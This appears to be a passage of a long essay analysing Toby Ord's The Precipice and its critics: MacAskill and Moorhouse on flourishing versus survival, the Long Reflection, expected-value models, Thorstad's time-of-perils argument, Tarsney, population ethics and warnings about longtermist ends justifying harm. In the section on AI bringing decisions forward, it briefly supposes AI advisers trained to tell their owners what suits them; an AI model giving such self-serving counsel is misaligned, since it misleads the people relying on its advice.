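MacAskill worries instead that humanity might survive, build a future that nearly everyone likes, and still miss most of what it could have had. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and its future if it survives would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add a 20% chance of that future, increasing expected value by 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, an increase of 72%, or 36 times as much.

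For a survival chance $S$ and an average value $F$ given survival, the comparison is

$$\frac{\text{gain from perfect flourishing}}{\text{gain from certain survival}}=\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}.$$

With Ord's five-in-six chance of avoiding existential catastrophe ($S$) and MacAskill's figure of 10% for the average value of futures in which humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible value ($F$), the problem of falling short of the best feasible future is 45 times as large as the problem of survival. Survival is the larger problem only if $F$ is greater than $S$, so on Ord's number $F$ would have to be more than five-sixths. These ratios don't show which problem is easier to make progress on, and MacAskill calls differences in tractability the strongest argument against his view.

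To explain why $F$ would be so low, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to picture a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people with hardly any war or suffering, then list ways it could still be badly flawed. People might fill the future with beings in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or sacrifice a great deal for knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. They might give digital minds too few rights, or so many votes that human values disappear. Different moral theories agree fairly well on how to help people today, but they could disagree enormously about what an advanced civilisation should build.

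In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one in a thousand reaches 0.48. A low value on a single factor can ruin the whole future, just as severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going well.

The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If one underlying trait, such as how carefully a society thinks, set all five scores, the average would rise to about 0.17, which is still low but more than five times the average for independent factors. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse go on to ask whether people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and act on it. They think this is unlikely enough that humanity will probably miss the target.

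A future is worth 10% if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. If the common-sense utopia is worth 10%, you should give up aguaranteed hundred billion happy people for an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. I suspect many people would reject it because of this implication, and would find Ord's lower bound much more valuable.

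Ord's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a slow failure to use humanity's potential. He granted in 2020 that including such cases would be nicer in some ways, but thought it would make the subject much vaguer. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill counts anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value as "not surviving". A permanent order that kept a modest part of the value could be an existential catastrophe for Ord but a failure of flourishing for MacAskill, so some of the 72% is risk that Ord already wants to reduce.

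### What the Long Reflection would need

Ord leaves the question of what the best future would be to the Long Reflection, the pause after humanity has made itself safe. People would discuss whether to build one unified future or let many different ones develop. Nobody would have to take part, and people could pursue other projects instead. Ord wants the discussion to reach conclusions that people would still agree with in a thousand years, not just a truce between whoever holds power at the time.

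Wiblin asked what might prevent this, and suggested market competition or values that people can't reconcile. Ord accepted both as real worries. If there is no single correct morality, he said, people should use the reflection to look for the best achievable compromise. He was encouraged that philosophers and writers have already begun the conversation and that hardly anyone is fighting over it. But the conversation may be peaceful only because nobody can act on the answers yet, and Ord expects that fighting could start once people can.

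A pause would also require restraint. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord said that slowing technology down is extremely difficult, because if one country holds back, others may go ahead. The same problem would apply to settling space, since humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting, but a group that waits could lose its share to one that doesn't. Ord's general remedy is to build institutions that overcome such conflicts between countries. The Long Reflection depends on institutions strong enough to restrain people who could gain whole star systems by not waiting.

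Some of the thinking can't wait that long. An academic review of Ord's book points out that philosophical questions affect which risks deserve attention now. The chance of existential catastrophe in the next century might be one in 1,000 instead of one in six, depending on how sceptical one should be about unprecedented events.

### If AI brings the decision forward

In 2020, Ord estimated about a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would be developed within a hundred years. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if AI drives explosive industrial growth, settlement beyond the Solar System could begin within years or decades. The first wave of settlers might claim nearly everything that will ever be available, and keep it. Under a first-come rule, a handful of people could end up owning most of the reachable universe. Equal shares would avoid that, but some owners would waste theirs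 or use them to do harm. Either way, people would make decisions that Ord wanted to postpone until after centuries of thought.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 post by a colleague of MacAskill's at Forethought, says that with AI doing the intellectual work, a few years of reflection might achieve more than people could in a thousand. It calls a thousand-year freeze on progress untenable and notes that Ord never meant the Long Reflection as an exact proposal. It still argues for waiting, because settlers a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery to the stars, and settlers today might take factory farms.

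One reader objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world, and preferred that humanity reflect while expanding. That approach makes sense for small, reversible experiments, but less so for claiming whole galaxies. I think the harder problem is that faster thinking doesn't guarantee faster agreement. People would still have to trust the conclusions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that biased training could produce AI advisers that tell their owners what suits those owners, for instance that digital minds have no moral claims.

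MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open include slowing the rapid growth of AI capabilities and making commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty dividing up space could expire after a few decades so that a better-informed generation could revise it. This would work only if those who gained from the first division could still be made to give up some of what they gained.

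## Ethics and expected value: how much is at stake

Ord needs the figures for duration, scale and quality because they feed a moral argument about what a small cut in existential risk is worth. The argument has five premises:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, its future could contain far more value than the present century.
2. A good life counts for as much in the distant future as it does now.
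3. It is good for there to be more good lives, even though people who never exist don't miss them.
4. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of that future value for good.
5. People alive today can make such a catastrophe less likely.

For anyone who ranks actions by expected value, even a tiny reduction in existential risk can outweigh large benefits to people alive now. If the future is worth 10,000 times as much as this century, raising the chance of reaching it by one in 10,000 is worth as much as the whole century.

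Ord's four other reasons to care about existential risk, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Ethics of existential risk* lists among his "moral foundations", depend less on the size of the future. Suppose humanity were bound to die out in 500 years whatever anyone did. The duty to people alive today would keep its full force, since even a one in 1,000 chance of extinction this century amounts to about eight million expected deaths. The duty to the past would mostly survive too. People can't repay the ancestors who left them language and medicine, but they could still pass these things on to a few more generations. Gambling with everyone's lives would still be reckless, although patience, another virtue Ord wants humanity to acquire, would matter less with little to wait for. Cosmic significance would weaken the most as a reason, because humanity might still be the only intelligent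 life in the universe but would have almost no time to do anything with that position.

### The area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, later gave the argument a mathematical form. He draws a graph with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment, $v(t)$, on the vertical axis. This could be happiness minus suffering per year, or something richer. If the future lasts $\tau$ years and the average value per year is $\bar v$, its total value is the area under the curve:

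$$V=\int_0^\tau v(t)\,dt=\bar v\,\tau.$$

At today's value per year, $v_0$, this century is worth $100v_0$. The future is therefore worth

$$\frac{V}{100v_0}=\frac{\bar v}{v_0}\times\frac{\tau}{100}$$

times as much as this century. The first factor is how much better an average future year is than a year now, and the second is the number of centuries. Ord thinks each could be a billion or more. He considers duration the more widely accepted of the two, and large enough to make the case without the other.

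An action's value is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it. Raising the value of every future year by 0.1% adds $V/1000$, and so does lowering the chance of imminent extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The framework itself does not favour survival over making the future better.

The sums work only if value can be added up and assigned to particular times. Many moral theories allow this, but a theory based on the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not. Ord also rejects discounting a benefit merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and most of the astronomical value would vanish. But he accepts discounting for the chance that humanity won't be there to enjoy the benefit. As *The discount rate is not zero* points out, he expects that chance to change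 over time.

### Ord's risk estimates

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the AI figure combines two guesses, a 50% chance that AI becomes more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and the risk from all natural causes together at about one in 10,000.

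Ord's estimate of natural risk has the best support. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries, and at a natural risk of 1% per century the odds of lasting that long would have been about one in 500 million. New technologies have no such record, so his larger estimates are mostly his own judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he offers them only to "show the right order of magnitude". In *Critical review of The Precipice*, James Fodor disputes even the order of magnitude, challenging the claim that this century is unusually dangerous.

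AI has advanced so quickly since 2020 that 50% for the whole century now looks low. If that figure were 90% and the second guess stayed the same, the risk from AI would be 18%. But the second guess could change too. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that attitudes to the danger had shifted faster than he expected, and that the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

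### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk can make protecting humanity less valuable, although the opposite might seem true.

Suppose every century is worth $v$, each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction, and somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. If it does survive, it can expect $1/r$ centuries in all, counting this one. The gain is

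$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

Ord puts the risk at one in six. Cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by one in 60, and since survival is worth $6v$, the gain is $0.1v$. A tenth of a century's value is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical, and a single project would achieve far less. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, which may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

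Making later centuries more valuable doesn't change this much. If the value of a century grew with the square of its number, the gain would be $6.6v$. If value stayed constant, even cutting the risk of every future century by a tenth would be worth only about $0.67v$.

The gain is much larger under the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk drops to one in a million per century after this one, surviving this century is worth about a million centuries, and the same cut in risk gains about $16,700v$. The table shows the gain under other assumptions, with risk at one in six while the danger lasts.

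| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16.7v | 3.3v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,700v | 3,230v | 2.3v |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be tiny.

Ord already knew this, because the model is his. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, described the resulting value as "large, but not overwhelming" and used the model to find which assumptions would make it vast. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote a longer exposition in 2017, says in a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that Appendix E of *The Precipice* is a shortened version of Ord's draft. So the disagreement is less about the mathematics than about whether risk will fall.

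Ord expects humanity's wisdom to catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this claim lacks detail, and notes that if technology created the danger, better technology could create more. Reducing the risk from one in six to one in a million would mean dividing it by more than 160,000. But uniting large countries, each with at least 5% of the world's people, would give their decision-makers at most twenty times as many people to care about.

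Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In it, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas Ord worries mainly about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Countries may also spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to others. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, which is a serious omission because Ord considers AI the largest risk.

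One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Cheap pathogen detection, settlements in space and AI systems that enforce treaties might make civilisation very stable, and Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that nothing like this will happen. Even a 1% credence that risk falls to one in a million after this century leaves an expected gain of about $167v$.

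That reply is strong, but the figure holds only if the worlds that become safe are as dangerous now as the others. Another reader suggested that they may already be less dangerous. If a civilisation capable of lasting safety faces a risk of only one in 60 this century, the expected gain from cutting that risk by a tenth falls to about $17v$. The number can also grow uncomfortably easily. A one-in-a-million credence that risk will fall to one in a trillion gives $16,700v$, as much as being certain of the original scenario.

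### Betting on the stars

In his appendix, Ord examines general patterns, such as whether lowering existential risk makes further reductions more or less worthwhile. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses specific numbers to test longtermism, the view that improving the longterm future is a key moral priority. He worries that people can't predict the effects of their actions far enough ahead.

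He compares two ways of spending $1 million. On public health, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. On existential risk, it raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years by a tiny amount $p$. Tarsney assumes that all human effort over those years could raise the chance by at least one percentage point, works out what share of that effort the money buys, and gets $p=2\times10^{-14}$. The benefit lasts until some event would have cancelled it anyway, such as a later catastrophe or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. If such events happen at a rate of $r$ per year, the money is worth

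$$p\int_0^{t_f}\left[v_e+v_s\,n(t)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

where $v_e$ is the yearly value of life on Earth, $v_s$ the yearly value at each settled star, $n(t)$ the number of settled stars and $t_f$ the time when the last stars burn out. Settlers set out in 1,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

Spending on existential risk has the higher expected value if $r$ is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. If humanity stays on Earth, $r$ has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or about one in 800,000 per century. This lower threshold, which applies to longtermists who doubt that people will ever reach the stars, assumes Tarsney's very pessimistic $p$. With $p=10^{-10}$ and a hundred times as much value on Earth as today, the spending has the higher expected value for an Earth-bound humanity even if $r$ is 0.006 per year, a risk of about 45% per century.

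Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He gives a probability of one in 1,000 to space settlement, one in 1,000 to $r$ being at most one in a million per year, and one in a million to each star supporting the equivalent of $10^{25}$ happy lives through simulated minds. Existential risk spending then has more than 100 billion times the expected value of public health spending, but nearly all of that advantage depends on all three being true, which has a probability of one in a trillion. Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism survives if people accept expected value however small the probabilities get. If they don't, he sees reasonable grounds for doubt, though there is no agreed rule for when a probability is small enough to ignore.

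### People who might never exist

Expected value calculations also depend on how we value people who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting view, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, because failing to create people wrongs no one. Extinction would still be terrible for everyone it killed, but the trillions of people who never lived would not add to the loss.

In *Population ethics and existential risk*, an appendix to the book, Ord (2020) replies that such views are mistaken about bad lives. If creating a happy person isn't good because that person would not otherwise have existed, it is hard to see why creating someone who will live in constant agony is bad. Some philosophers accept an asymmetry, that expected misery is a reason against creating a life but expected happiness is not a reason for it. Taken strictly, this makes extinction look attractive, since any long future will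 contain some miserable lives and the happy ones can't make up for them.

Person-affecting views also fit poorly with ordinary concern for future generations. A policy that ruins the climate in 200 years will change who meets whom and therefore who is born. The people living in the ruined climate would not have existed without the policy, so it hasn't made them worse off, yet the policy still seems wrong.

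Ord doesn't claim to have settled population ethics, but he thinks preventing extinction is imperative even after taking seriously the theories that may be indifferent to it. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* responds with a good argument that reducing existential risk would still have some value on a person-affecting view, but perhaps so much less that improving animals' lives in the near term should come first. It adds that on a view with the asymmetry, an unrecoverable collapse might not matter much if the survivors' lives were still worth living. Ord can therefore defend protecting humanity, but not the astronomical figures, without settling population ethics.

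### How people judge extinction

A reader complains in *Book review* that Ord's arguments against letting humanity die out feel excessive because nearly everyone presumably agrees with him. People do agree that extinction would be bad, but most don't seem to think so for Parfit's reason.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of his comparison in experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

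In one British experiment, only 23% chose the difference between the two catastrophes. The share rose to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and to 44% when the victims were zebras. This suggests that the thought of billions of deaths distracts people from the future. Drawing attention to the long-term consequences raised the share to 50%, and telling participants that survival would lead to a very good future raised it to 77%.

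So Ord has a practical reason to write a chapter describing what humanity could become. Still, people can accept a wonderful future in a thought experiment more easily than they can believe in one. The experiments also measure people's judgements, which could be mistaken in either version.

Parfit's comparison also depends on whether the survivors repopulate the world. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* summarises the argument of Alexandrie and Eden (2025), who accept the ethics but dispute the assumptions about population. If a war killed 99% of people and the population eventually recovered, the long-run loss would be small. But if every later generation were also 99% smaller, the war would already have prevented 99% of future lives, and extinction would prevent only the remaining 1%.

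### Harm now for the sake of later

Enormous numbers can also make terrible acts look worthwhile. Suppose the future could hold ten quadrillion lives. An act that killed a billion people but raised the chance of reaching that future by one in a million would add ten expected lives for every one it took.

The philosopher Peter Singer warns in "The Hinge of History" (2021) that a focus on extinction can make present problems seem almost insignificant and can justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He compares this with the way Soviet leaders used the promise of a communist utopia. Émile P. Torres makes a harsher version of the charge in "Against Longtermism" (2021) and regards the whole outlook as dangerous. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more concerned that a small group with an unusual idea of utopia has too much influence over how people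 define and study risks that affect everyone.

Ord denies that high stakes justify ruthless methods. In *The Precipice* he tells readers never to give up their integrity, however important the cause. He also says that the area under the curve measures only value, which leaves open whether some freedoms or rules should never be overridden.

Ord returned to the subject after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was making money to give it away. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord compared virtue to a multiplier on a person's impact, mostly between −1 and +1. Someone with great resources and a bad character can do great harm, so becoming more effective is no substitute for becoming trustworthy. He also warned against pursuing any one goal at the expense of everything else, because maximizing a single measure tends to damage whatever it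 leaves out. People with different moral views can often do better by compromising. Even someone who judges everything by its consequences should judge character and habits that way, as well as single acts.

This is good advice for anyone tempted by fraud or violence, because such people are usually wrong about the benefits. It gives less protection when the benefits really would outweigh the harm, since the multiplier is itself an argument about consequences. To rule out the act that kills a billion people, Ord needs a moral limit that no amount of future value can override. His framework allows for one, but the five premises don't provide it. Even with such a limit, Cremer and Kemp's complaint would remain, because people can respect everyone's rights and still have too much say over which risks the rest of humanity takes.
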